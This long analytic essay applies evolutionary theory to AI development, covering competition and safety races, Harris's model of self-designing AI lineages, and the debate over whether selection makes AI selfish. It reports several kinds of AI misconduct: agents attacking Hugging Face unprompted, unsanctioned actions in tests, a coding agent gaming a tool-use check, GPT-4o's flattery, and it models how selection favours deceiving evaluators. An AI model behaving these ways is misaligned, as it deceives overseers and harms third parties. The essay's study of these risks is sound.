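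Han and colleagues also tried a conditional strategy, which begins safely and then copies the rival's previous move. It did not change the thresholds when the prize was close. Adding more companies to each race made things worse, because at least one was then more likely to cut corners and win. If the prize is distant, everyday profits matter more and safe strategies do better. In some of these cases, they even recommend encouraging risk.

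That advice depends on whose losses they count. They measure social welfare as the average payoff to the competitors. They also analysed a version in which a disaster harms the other companies in the race, but the public isn't one of the players. A government that also counted harm to the public would want safety at much lower levels of risk.

The model also favours unsafe development by assuming that cutting corners always makes a company faster and that customers don't pay extra for safety. Han and colleagues acknowledge that unsafe behaviour might instead delay the finish, for example by reducing trust in AI, and that general AI may require several races rather than one. Whether customers will pay for safety is an empirical question, and the history of other dangerous technologies is relevant evidence.

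### Aviation and nuclear energy

An informal argument holds that rivalry between developers favours unsafe AI. Testing takes time, and a rival can use that time to win customers. Customers notice at once when a model is more capable, but they may use it for years before a rare, disastrous fault appears. A company that waits also loses revenue that could have paid for its next model. Its managers therefore have a reason to test less or give their AI more freedom, even if they would all prefer a slower industry. Hendrycks expects this pressure to favour deceptive and power-seeking systems.

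Boudry and Friederich reply that competition has made some dangerous technologies safer. Airlines compete for passengers who care a great deal about safety, so they publicise their safety records and investigate accidents thoroughly. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, the airline's security failures led to expensive legal settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. In Price equation terms, the covariance between airlines' safety and their growth was positive. Boudry and Friederich also credit better engineering and national and international regulation for the improvement in safety.

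Boudry and Friederich's other example is nuclear energy. The estimated frequency of damage to reactor cores fell over the decades, although early critics had predicted that competition to build cheap reactors quickly would weaken safety standards. Even counting accidents, nuclear energy now causes few deaths per unit of energy compared with other sources. Households can't easily choose their electricity by the safety of the reactor, so regulation probably did more than customers to improve safety. Boudry and Friederich mention analysts who think the rules have become excessive and have held the industry back. An operator can bear such rules more easily when other operators have to follow them too.

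Aviation is a less encouraging precedent for AI because an unsafe airline endangers its own customers, while an AI system may harm people who aren't its customers. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face's systems without being asked to. Customers who wanted capable agents had no direct reason to switch developers, since the damage fell on someone else. Liability law can make the developer pay for such damage, and Boudry and Friederich include it, along with regulation and consumers' preferences, among the conditions for their optimism.

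Boudry and Friederich also concede two differences between AI and technologies such as reactors and aircraft. Engineers can list the main ways in which a reactor can fail, such as losing its coolant, and regulators can check each one. Advanced AI could do harm in far more ways, from helping someone make a biological weapon to concentrating political power. Engineers also understand reactors and aircraft much better than they understand the inside of a neural network. Boudry and Friederich answer that breeders worked for centuries without knowing how heredity worked. Some of their crops turned poisonous, as potatoes often did, but people still controlled selection. This is a reasonable answer about control, but it does little to address the worry that AI could turn out harmful even when people control its selection.

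### Promises and delays in 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards that its models need as they become more capable. It used to include a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

This is fairly direct evidence of pressure between companies, because the rule now depends on what rivals are doing. Anthropic changed its own routine before it could shrink while a reckless company grew, so the change belongs in the last term of the Price equation even though competition prompted it. The new rule resembles the conditional strategy in the race model, which starts safe but doesn't stay safe if no one else does. In that model, this strategy doesn't resolve the companies' dilemma when the prize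 is close.

By September, Amodei was asking the whole industry to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a more capable swarm than the one that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading developer gives outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have.
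2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised that his company would do the same, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported. Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support for the proposal, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

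OpenAI copied a safety routine from a direct rival, which supports Amodei's claim that companies can raise one another's standards. But letting evaluators in, the step OpenAI copied, is the one that least disadvantages a developer in a race, because it doesn't by itself delay a model. The second step would cause a delay, and no developer took it alone. Rivals who agree to hold back a product may also break competition law. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) addresses this problem. President Trump, whose government could have helped, rejected the slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins".

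Companies have also found it harder to copy the practice of giving evaluators access than the promise to do so. thezvi judges that the companies are doing some good by letting evaluators in but aren't giving them the full access of an employee. Such access is expensive and inconvenient, and even a company with nothing shameful to hide has trade secrets.

Anthropic went further on its own in November. It postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve future ones (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). Amodei wants a law that would make every leading American developer wait 60 to 90 days. Like the reactor rules, such a law would let a company comply without falling behind its American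 rivals.

Six weeks is a substantial delay if Amodei is right that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that he said no security incident had prompted the delay. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary, quotes a critic who thought that Anthropic had missed its schedule and presented this as restraint. It also points out that Anthropic's investor prospectus had described a delay of more than a month as protection against theft of the model's weights. A company has commercial reasons to prevent theft, so the delay may not show how much revenue Anthropic would give up for the public's sake.

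Rivals didn't obviously wait. Freedom Bunker counts four Gemini 4 models that Google released between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic also kept releasing models after its call to slow down, including Claude Opus 5.5 ten days later and two more on 9 November. "We called for pacing, not pausing," said Dianne Penn, its head of product management for research. Anthropic announced only after those releases that it was holding back new frontier models until it could detect misuse better.

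### Did caution cost Anthropic growth?

If selection between companies punished caution, a developer that gave up time and sales for safety should have grown more slowly. Amodei says that Anthropic has done this "at many points". Its revenue still rose fourteenfold, from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. OpenAI grew more slowly from a larger base, by a factor of at most three and a half in well under two years. Sherwood News reported that its annualised revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025, and Axios, relying on unnamed sources, put its recurring revenue near $70 billion a year in late September 2026.

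By then the two were probably about the same size. Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter, or $68 billion a year, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Revenue had more than doubled between the first and second quarters but rose by only 47% in the third. The company also went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported the change on 2 November, weeks before Amodei announced the training delay, so the delay can't explain it.

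Taken at face value, these figures are the opposite of the invented case, since the company better known for caution multiplied. But a company known for caution doesn't necessarily build cautious models. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the models' 19 unsanctioned actions in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in late July. Anthropic also warned investors that its use of AI in research might make its models' capabilities advance faster than its safety work, according to CNA's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs*.

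The figures also don't show why customers came. Some businesses may have chosen Anthropic because they trusted it, and others because Claude was good at writing code. Because the comparison covers only two companies, one popular product could account for the whole difference in growth.

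## Why a lineage's future can outweigh a model's present success

Anthropic has warned investors that AI-assisted research could advance its models' capabilities faster than its safety work. This warning assumes that current models help build later ones. A model that helps build its successors can succeed by attracting users and computing power itself or by designing successors that attract them. Being good at one doesn't guarantee being good at the other, so a popular model's lineage may shrink while a less popular model's lineage keeps growing.

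### A tree of programs

In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, works out what would follow if AI systems designed their own replacements. He places every possible program on a branching tree, with the first program at the root and branches leading from each program to those it might design. Each program determines the probability of each possible successor. For example, a program might have a 70% chance of designing program B and a 30% chance of designing program C.

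In Harris's theory, people can't set these odds, because a program does whatever its code makes the computer do. They control fitness instead, by deciding how much computing power to give each program's descendants. They might base the decision on how well the program does some other job, or on their own judgment after talking to it. In symbols,

yₘ(t + 1) = Σ Qₘₙ fₙ yₙ(t)

Here yₙ(t) is the number of copies of program n in generation t, fₙ is its fitness, Qₘₙ is the chance that n designs m, and the sum runs over all programs n. If the program in the example has 100 copies and a fitness of 2, the next generation contains 140 copies of B and 60 of C.

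Most DNA mutations are small and random, and they are roughly reversible, since a letter that changes from A to G can later change back. Biologists can therefore picture a population moving among a fixed set of genotypes until it settles into a stable mixture, in which selection raises fitness as fast as mutation lowers it. On Harris's tree, by contrast, a successor may have little in common with its designer, and no line returns to a program it has left. The number of programs that would fit in a terabyte of memory has about 2.4 trillion digits, though nearly all of them would crash or do nothing. Harris sees no reason to expect evolution among the rest to settle into a stable mixture.

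Even in biology, the genotype that is fittest now doesn't always win. If one genotype leaves ten offspring, nine with fatal mutations, and another leaves three healthy ones, the second line grows faster. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest", because a genotype on a broad, low plateau of fitness can beat one on a tall, narrow peak. Experiments with viruses have confirmed the effect.

### The lineage exponent

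Harris measures a program's long-run success by its *lineage exponent*. Start with one copy of program n and let Zₙ(s) be the number of its descendants after s generations. The lineage exponent is

gₙ = lim Zₙ(s)^(1/s) as s → ∞

A line's exponent is the geometric mean of the factors by which it multiplies in each generation, over the very long run. A line whose average fitness alternates between 1 and 4 has an exponent of 2, because two generations together multiply it by 4.

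Suppose program A has a fitness of 4, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1. Program B and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. Starting with one copy of each, the two lines develop as follows:

| Generation | A's line | B's line | A's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 10 | 4 | 1,024 | 0.4% |

A's line never shrinks, but its share of the population does. Its lineage exponent is 1, since 4^(1/s) approaches 1 as s grows, while B's is 2. A comparison after one generation would favor A, even though B's lineage grows faster in the long run.

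Harris proves that a program's lineage exponent can't be higher than that of any of its ancestors. A program's descendants are also its ancestors' descendants, so each ancestor's line must grow at least as fast in the long run. A design choice can therefore lower the exponent but never raise it. If every program has a well-defined exponent, any branch whose exponent has fallen below the root's may do well for a while, but its share of the population eventually goes to zero.

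A line with a higher exponent can take a long time to catch up. If A's line kept a fitness of 4 for 50 generations before falling to 1, its exponent would still be 1, but B's line wouldn't catch up until generation 100. Developers release a few generations of models a year at most, so a difference in exponents matters to them only if it shows up early.

### Choosing parents by their descendants

A breeder can estimate a lineage's future from its descendants so far, as dairy farmers have long done by judging bulls by their daughters' milk. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to coding agents that edit their own code. The Darwin Gödel Machine chooses parents largely by their own test scores, but Wang and colleagues found that such scores correlate only weakly with how well an agent's descendants eventually do.

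The system pools the results of an agent and all its descendants, a group that biologists call a clade. It then estimates the agent's promise as the share of its tests that the clade has passed. Suppose agent A passes 6 of its 10 tests and its three children pass 3 of 10 each, while agent B passes 4 of 10 and its three children pass 6 of 10 each. A's clade has passed 15 out of 40, or 37.5%, and B's has passed 22 out of 40, or 55%. The system will usually choose B as the next parent, although A is the better programmer.

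On the SWE-bench Verified coding benchmark, the system found better agents than earlier methods did, in less than half the computing time. The choice of parents may not account for all of this improvement, because Wang and colleagues also let the system stop testing a new agent as soon as it looks unpromising, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new agent on many tasks. Their goal is a clade that contains one excellent agent by the end of the run, while Harris's lineage exponent counts all the descendants.

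*CATArena* (2025) tested agents that revise their strategies between rounds of a tournament, and found that a high starting score didn't guarantee later improvement. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro started badly at the board game Gomoku but improved quickly, while in chess most agents barely improved or got worse. Agents often replaced a good strategy with a worse one. The models in these agents are now old, and newer ones may revise their work better, but the results show that performing well and improving are separate abilities.

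### When fitness rises

Evolution does not always raise fitness, but the geneticist Ronald Fisher proved in 1930 that it does when offspring inherit their parents' fitness exactly. This follows from the Price equation if the trait is fitness itself. The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, so average fitness rises by the variance divided by the average. In the herd of four deer with fitnesses of 1, 1, 3 and 3, the variance is 1 and the average is 2, so average fitness rises to 2.5.

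Inheritance is far from exact when AI systems design very different successors. On Harris's tree, fitness can even fall forever. The simplest example is a tree without branches, in which each program can design only one successor and each successor is a little less fit than the last. Selection can't stop the decline because there are no alternatives to select from.

Harris then looks for conditions that would prevent this. One is that every program has at least some fixed chance, η, of designing a successor as fit as itself or fitter. This condition keeps the long-run geometric mean at or above ηf*, where f* is the highest fitness that any program on the tree can reach or approach. With a chance of 10% and a top fitness of 10, that floor is only 1, and average fitness can keep rising above it and falling below it.

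A stronger condition involves *locked copies*, which have the same fitness as the program that made them and produce only further copies of themselves. If every program has at least a fixed chance η of making a locked copy, and fitness has an upper limit, then average fitness converges to f* and almost the whole population ends up close to that value.

The proof compares growth rates. Take η = 10% and f* = 10 again, and call a locked copy "high" if its fitness is above 9.4. Some program on the tree has a fitness of, say, 9.5, and once it makes a locked copy, that copy's line multiplies by 9.5 every generation. All programs other than high locked copies grow more slowly than this line. Those with a fitness of 9.4 or less multiply by at most 9.4. Fitter ones lose at least a tenth of their successors to high locked lines, so the rest multiply by at most 0.9 × 10 = 9. The high locked copies therefore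 take over. The same argument works for any threshold between 9 and 10, so average fitness gets arbitrarily close to 10.

A locked copy in this sense has to keep receiving computing power and multiplying, so the weights that Anthropic keeps in storage don't qualify. A developer would come closer by continuing to run every old version in proportion to its performance, but the cost of serving old models discourages this.

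The upper limit on fitness also matters. Without one, a new program can be so fit that its lineage far outnumbers all earlier locked copies, even if most of its successors are failures. If this keeps happening, a large part of the population can repeatedly have very low fitness while average fitness reaches ever higher peaks.

### If deception adds to fitness

High fitness is good for people only if they give computing power to programs that are good for them. Harris considers evaluators who can be fooled, supposing that a program's fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real ability and one from deceiving them, and that programs pass on the two parts independently. If the conditions about locked copies and limited fitness also hold, both parts converge to their highest reachable values.

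Suppose ability can contribute up to 6 to a program's fitness and deception up to 4. A fully able, honest program has a fitness of 6, and an equally able, fully deceptive one has a fitness of 10. If their lineages start with equal shares and keep those fitness values, the honest lineage's share falls to about 7% after five generations. Evaluators would see steady improvement, only some of which would be real.

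This result depends on deception raising an AI's fitness on balance. If Boudry is right that deception currently lowers it, the same selection would remove deception. The assumption that deception and capability are inherited independently is also doubtful, since more capable programs may be better at deceiving people.

Harris tentatively suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgment. Flattery doesn't help a program pass a test that only checks whether its code runs. He acknowledges that programs could still exploit flaws in the test, and one of Zhang and colleagues' coding agents has already done so. According to *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, the researchers were checking whether agents falsely claimed to have used tools, and the agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the check relied on. This had much the same effect as deceiving a human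 judge. Automatic tests may therefore reduce selection for flattering or misleading people without making the results trustworthy.

Even honest evaluation may not be enough if one program can do enormous harm. Harris shows that the expected benefit to people settles at the level associated with the highest fitness, provided that the benefit varies smoothly with fitness and is bounded. If a single rare failure can cause unlimited damage, it doesn't help that almost every other program is close to the best.

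### What the tree leaves out

In Harris's tree, each program has exactly one designer. His theory therefore excludes merging, the reuse of code from older systems, and all other horizontal transfer. It also leaves out communication and alliances between AI systems, as well as programs that change how they design successors in response to rivals or people.

The most serious omission is exchange between lineages, because developers borrow from each other all the time. Suppose that before A's line dwindles, B's line adopts the feature that made A so fit. That feature then spreads through B's descendants, even though A's lineage exponent is still 1. The exponent correctly predicts which line dies out, but not which traits survive. Borrowing also undermines the rule that exponents can't rise from ancestor to descendant, since a line can gain something that none of its ancestors could have designed.

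The coding agents in *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) borrow in this way. When an agent fails a task, the system shows it the record of an agent from another branch that tried the same task. The first agent identifies what the other did differently and uses this to rewrite its own code, without copying the other's code. The system adds the new agent to the first agent's branch, so the family tree shows only one parent even though the improvement drew on two branches.

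With this system, an agent built on the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B went from 50.8% to 93.3% on the Polyglot coding benchmark. The evolved code scored 96.9% when Liu and colleagues used it with DeepSeek-V4-Pro instead. These scores don't show how much the exchange contributed, because the system also has agents compare their own attempts at several tasks. Liu and colleagues also ran a simulation, but they set how much comparison improved the chance of a successful repair, so it can't show that real agents get that benefit.

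### Darwinian, Lamarckian and agent-directed adaptation

Harris's theorems describe where evolution ends up, but not how long it takes to get there. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, by Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao of MIT, compares the speeds of three kinds of evolution after the environment changes.

In one theory, the environment switches at random between two states. Each individual takes one of two actions and reproduces only if its action suits the current state. All individuals face the same state, so a lineage whose members all take the same action dies out the first time that action is wrong. In the long run, a lineage does best by dividing its members between the actions in proportion to how often each state occurs. If the first state occurs 60% of the time, 60% of the members should take the action that suits it.

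Lo and Zhao then change the odds of the first state from 40% to 60%. One individual in 10,000 already belongs to a line with the new best behaviour, and the rest still follow the old one. The population can adapt in three ways:

- In *Darwinian* evolution, behaviours stay fixed, so the rare well-adapted line has to outgrow the other.
- In *Lamarckian* evolution, the badly adapted line also learns. It closes 10% of the remaining gap in each generation and passes on what it has learned.
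- In *agent-directed* evolution, the badly adapted line also generates variants of itself before it learns. Each variant closes a random part of the gap, up to half, and an outside evaluator picks the best.

Lo and Zhao measure how much growth the population loses by behaving differently from the new ideal. In 200,000 simulations, the average number of generations needed to reduce this loss was:

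| Loss remaining | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Agent-directed, one variant | Agent-directed, ten variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

Under Lamarckian evolution, the learning line has 0.9²², or about 10%, of its original gap left after 22 generations. The loss is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, so about 1% of the original loss remains. Under Darwinian evolution, most of the time passes while a rare line becomes common. If that line were absent at the start, the population would never adapt, because Lo and Zhao leave out mutation.

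Lamarckian evolution is faster here only because learning is quick enough. If the line closed 1% of the gap in each generation instead of 10%, it would need 223 generations to reduce the loss to 1%, and Darwinian evolution would be faster. For the long-run rates, the condition is

λ > 1 − e^(−Δ)

where λ is the fraction of the gap closed by learning and Δ is the well-adapted line's initial advantage in growth per generation. With these settings, learning has to close more than 7.8% of the gap.

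Extra variants speed up adaptation, but each one adds less than the last. Ten variants reduce the time to reach 1% from 6.2 generations to 3.9, and twenty reduce it only to about 3.7. If variants cost money, an agent that wants to adapt as cheaply as possible should limit how many it generates. It should generate fewer for harder problems, where even the best variant makes little progress.

These speeds depend on the generous assumption that every variant is an improvement and the evaluator always picks the best one. Harris allows for successors that are worse than their designers, which is why he needs locked copies to guarantee progress. Lo and Zhao relax part of their assumption by considering an evaluator with the wrong target. The agent then approaches that target as quickly as it would have approached the right one, and generating more variants gets it there sooner.

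Natural selection can correct the population's behaviour, because the line with the right behaviour still grows faster. But if the wrong target is close to the right one, the difference in growth is small. With the settings above and a target of 65% instead of 60%, the agent approaches the wrong target more than 70 times as fast as selection corrects the error. Selection also works only if some of the population has kept the right behaviour, so it cannot correct the error if a developer has replaced every older version with the agent's descendants.

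### Do models design their successors yet?

The coding agents built by Zhang, Wang, Liu and their colleagues do design successors, but they change only the code around a language model, not its weights. The agents in *Hyperagents* (2026) can also edit the procedure that makes these changes, so they can pass on a new way of designing successors as well as a new design. In Harris's terms, this could change the odds for every later generation.

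Much of the public evidence about large commercial models comes from Anthropic. In June 2026 the company reported that Claude was writing most of its code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gave a lower share than a headline in The Decoder, which put it at over 90%. Human review had become the bottleneck because Claude was producing code faster than people could check it.

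A model can write code for its successor without designing it. If engineers decide what the next model should be and Claude writes the programs they ask for, another competent model might write programs that do the same job. The successor would then hardly depend on which model wrote the code, and under Harris's theory, a model gets credit only for the differences it makes to its successors. A direct test would be to give two models the same research budget and see whether the systems they produce differ in consistent ways.

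Choosing what to try next is closer to design. According to the news site gentic.news, Anthropic compared its models' choices of the next step in research sessions with the choices people had made. The best model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026. But this doesn't show that a model can choose which problems are worth studying, which people still do better, according to the same article.

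By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. This is the most relevant figure, but also one of the hardest to verify. Anthropic decided what counts as leading and, as it acknowledged, used its own models as raters. It also sells the product it was measuring. The increase may be more informative than the 26% itself, if the raters applied the same standard throughout.

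In an outside test, described in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two case studies can't establish how often this happens, and they don't contradict Anthropic's figure, since a model could lead a quarter of a company's work and still fail at open-ended research. But they suggest that models are least reliable at the part of research that most resembles designing a successor.

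Anthropic describes three possible futures: progress slows, AI makes research much more efficient while people keep control of its direction, or AI systems build their successors themselves. The Decoder reports that Anthropic sees itself on the second path. In that case, people influence both how likely each possible successor is and how much computing power it gets. Harris's assumption that people control only the computing power fits the third path.

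## Who benefits when a model is copied

As long as people decide which AI models to build and how much computing power each one gets, they will mostly decide for their own reasons. For example, a company runs another thousand copies of a model because customers pay for its answers. The extra copies do not necessarily benefit the model.

### Three senses of benefit

Something can benefit from selection by leaving more copies of itself. It can also benefit by having traits that past selection built up to help it survive, such as a deer's fast legs. Or it can be better off, which for a person or an animal means having a better life, and for a company or an investor usually means having more money.

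When biologists ask who benefits, they are usually asking about copies or adaptations, and neither has to make a creature better off. Hendrycks gives the example of lions. A lioness with young cubs is less ready to mate, so a male often kills cubs that another male fathered and then has his own with her. By one estimate, this accounts for a quarter of cub deaths. Genes for killing cubs spread faster than genes for kindness to all cubs would, but lions as a whole do not seem better off for it.

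OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. Each sense of benefit gives a different list of winners from that release:

| | More copies? | Traits shaped for its own survival? | Better off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes, while OpenAI ran many instances | Hardly, since training shaped them to produce answers that earned rewards | Only if a file or a running model can have a good or bad life |
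| Character | Yes, in imitations as well as in GPT-4o itself | Perhaps slightly, because users' liking for it helped to keep it in use | Only if a character can have a good or bad life |
| Developer | No, though OpenAI grew and rivals could copy its methods | Partly, if competition has shaped its routines | Yes, if the model brought in more than it cost |
| Investors | No | No | Yes, if their shares rose in value |
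| Users | No | No | Many were, but the flattery probably harmed some |

A model's weights can be copied many thousands of times after a release, and no one may be able to say that this was good for the weights. Investors can still make a great deal of money from the release, even if they leave no copies of anything.

Of the possible beneficiaries, the character most plausibly has a trait that helped it survive. Users' approval influenced which updates OpenAI released, and GPT-4o's conversational style was one reason OpenAI brought it back in August 2025. But that is only a few rounds of selection, with people choosing each time. No chatbot's manner has gone through anything like the many generations of selection that reshaped the finches' beaks.

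### Can a file be better off for being copied?

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry comes close to the view that interests come from selection. Some moths have wing markings that deceive predators. Neither the moths nor their genes are aware of this, but Boudry says the genes have "interests" because how common they become depends on whether the deception works. He thinks a language model in use has no such stake, because its future copying doesn't depend on how well it deceives people.

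That goes too far as a description of current models. Developers train on users' ratings and look at usage when they choose between versions, so a model that misleads people in ways they like can end up with more copies or successors. Boudry could answer that this feedback works through people's decisions and has lasted for very few rounds. On his view, that would make a model's interests weak but wouldn't remove them.

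The view that selection alone gives a thing interests that matter also includes too much. The smallpox virus had a far longer history of selection than any AI system, and people eradicated it. On this view, eradication was a loss to the virus that should be weighed, however lightly, against the lives saved. Almost nobody counts that loss at all, and Boudry's quotation marks around "interests" suggest that he wouldn't either. He uses the word to explain why deception evolves, and that explanation doesn't require a virus or a gene to have interests that matter.

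On the rival view, only a being that can feel has interests. The philosopher Peter Singer argued in *Animal Liberation* (1975) that kicking a stone along a road doesn't harm it, because a stone can't suffer, but a mouse has an interest in not being kicked. On this view, a weights file in storage has no interests. A running instance might have them if it feels anything, but nobody currently knows how to establish whether it does.

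If Singer is right, copying a model is not in itself good or bad for the model. Copying multiplies whatever experiences the instances have, so it would be a disaster if ten thousand instances suffered. If they enjoyed their work, there would be more enjoyment in total than with one instance, but the gain would go to the new instances, not to the file.

The two views disagree about an AI that can feel pain but came from a single run of gradient descent, with no population and no rivals. Such an AI seems to have interests, because its pain would be bad for it whatever its origin, but it would have none if interests came only from selection. Selection may explain why animals feel pain, but the pain is bad because of how it feels. The capacity to feel is therefore a better guide than a history of selection to whether something can be better off, though its history of selection is more useful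 for predicting what it is likely to do.

When Hendrycks calls an AI selfish, he is referring to the spread of its information, not its wellbeing. He thinks unrestrained evolution could even be bad for AI systems. Animals have evolved claws, shells and toxins in arms races that cause suffering, waste resources and often leave a species no better off than its ancestors. AI systems that can suffer might end up in the same position.

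### Crops, dogs and Darwin's contrast

Farm animals have been very successful if success is measured by the number of copies. Boudry and Friederich say that people and their livestock make up more than 96% of total mammal mass.

Charles Darwin began *On the Origin of Species* (1859) with breeders. As Boudry and Friederich describe it, he started with "methodical selection", in which a breeder has a goal in mind, then moved to "unconscious selection", in which people favour certain animals without trying to change the breed, and then to natural selection, in which nobody chooses. ChatGPT users who click thumbs-up are selecting unconsciously in Darwin's sense. Comparing the first and last kinds in his fourth chapter, Darwin wrote that "Man selects only for his own good", while nature selects only for the good "of the being which she tends".

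The remark about nature makes more sense if "good" refers to whom a trait serves. If it means welfare, the remark is too generous, as the lion cubs show. A deer's speed is useful to the deer, but a dairy cow gives far more milk than her calf could drink, and maize holds its seeds so tightly in the husk that it needs people to sow them.

High milk yield helps a cow leave descendants because farmers breed from good milkers, so asking whether a trait leads to more copies doesn't distinguish the two kinds of trait. A more useful test is to imagine that the breeder has gone. The deer's speed would still help it, while the cow's surplus milk would be a burden. A language model's politeness is like the milk, since it would not help keep the model running if nobody were choosing between models. An ability to acquire computing power would be more like the deer's speed.

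Animals whose lines have multiplied may live well or badly. Many pet dogs live comfortably, and their breeds have multiplied because people enjoy their company. The commercial hens in Muir's trial came from a line that breeders had multiplied for its output, yet most of them died when they had to share cages. A neutered cat may live a long and pleasant life without having any kittens.

### From Lewontin's conditions to selfish AI

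Hendrycks's case that evolution will turn AI systems against people's interests doesn't depend on whether they can feel. It has six steps:

1. There will be many AI agents, and they will differ from one another.
2. Later agents will resemble earlier ones.
3. Some kinds of agent will spread faster than others.
4. Natural selection will therefore act on AI agents, and may become the dominant influence on them.
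5. Natural selection usually produces selfish behaviour.
6. The most influential AI agents will therefore probably be selfish.

He expects variety because different users want different specialists, and because a mixed group of systems tends to make better decisions than a single one. To show how agents could differ in fitness, he imagines one that is easy to switch off and another that is so involved in daily operations that switching it off would be a nuisance. The first is more likely to be switched off. He also compares an agent told never to break the law with one told not to get caught. The law-abiding agent has fewer options, so it will sometimes lose to the other. These differences can affect which agents survive even if none of them wants to survive.

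The first three steps are sound as long as we specify the agents. Model versions and characters qualify, but identical instances don't, because they don't vary.

Step 4 is less secure. In an appendix, Hendrycks gives Godfrey-Smith's stricter version of Lewontin's conditions. A trait will evolve by natural selection if individuals vary in it, if it helps cause differences in how much information they leave behind, and if later generations retain the variation "without developmental bias". Developmental bias means that offspring tend to differ from their parents in a particular direction. This bias is common in AI development because engineers change models on purpose. Even the descriptions of models on Hugging Face changed in consistent directions from parent to child.

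The last term of the Price equation represents this bias. When that term is large, selection can still act, but it no longer determines which way the population changes. Suppose reckless agents spread 10% faster than careful ones, while engineers make every new version more careful than its parent. The average agent could become more careful even though selection favours recklessness.

Step 5 depends on what "selfish" means. Hendrycks uses the word for behaviour that increases the spread of an agent's own information, often at the expense of others. His examples include an AI that puts people out of work and one so charming that users protest when its owner wants to remove it. By this definition, an honest assistant would also come close to being selfish if people copied it for its honesty. Such a broad definition makes step 5 nearly true by definition, but it also means that step 6 is no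 longer alarming.

A "selfish" AI is alarming only if "selfish" means something like deceptive or power-hungry, and whether selection produces those traits depends on what it rewards. Hendrycks says that selfishness in his sense doesn't always involve seeking power or preserving oneself. For example, elephants evolve to be smaller and weaker where there are no predators, because unneeded strength wastes resources.

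### Degrees of Darwinian evolution

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems could meet Lewontin's conditions but think we can infer little from this about how the systems will turn out. They follow Godfrey-Smith in treating being Darwinian as a matter of degree. In a clear case, offspring are accurate but imperfect copies of their parents, small changes in design usually make small changes in fitness, and individuals succeed mainly because of their own features. Other cases are marginal. Most computer viruses copy themselves and some spread further than others, but the copies don't vary. Cells in a growing body multiply at different rates, but this needn't reflect any difference in fitness.

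AI development is a marginal case of evolution by natural selection in several ways. File copying is too accurate to supply variation, and engineers often replace large parts of a system at once. A version may also succeed more because it is the default than because of its own features.

For Boudry and Friederich, the most important difference is that intelligent people direct the process, influencing which variants arise and, more importantly, which ones reproduce. Biologists commonly use control of reproduction as the test of domestication. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, because most of them choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich judged that AI passed the test easily when they wrote, since people decided which systems to develop, approve and release.

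This exposes a gap between steps 4 and 6. Hendrycks uses Lewontin's conditions to establish that selection will occur, and those conditions also cover breeding by people. But his evidence that selection produces selfishness comes from lions, cuckoos and parasites, which nobody bred. Dogs meet the same conditions, yet many breeds turned out meek and obedient, partly because people kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding. So we can't infer selfish behaviour from Lewontin's conditions without knowing who or what is doing the selecting.

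Hendrycks anticipated this reply. He sees little point in separating artificial from natural selection, because rivalry between companies and countries forces developers to choose whatever keeps them competitive. He also thinks people may come to depend on some systems too heavily to remove them, just as it is too late to shut down the internet and design a safer one.

Rivalry limits a developer's choices, but it doesn't turn breeding into unguided selection. A dog breeder who has to sell puppies to pay the rent still chooses which dogs to breed, and chooses them to suit the buyers. The point about dependence is stronger. If a hospital can't function without an AI system, its managers have no real control over the system's reproduction. By Boudry and Friederich's test, that system would be less domesticated than one the hospital could easily stop using.

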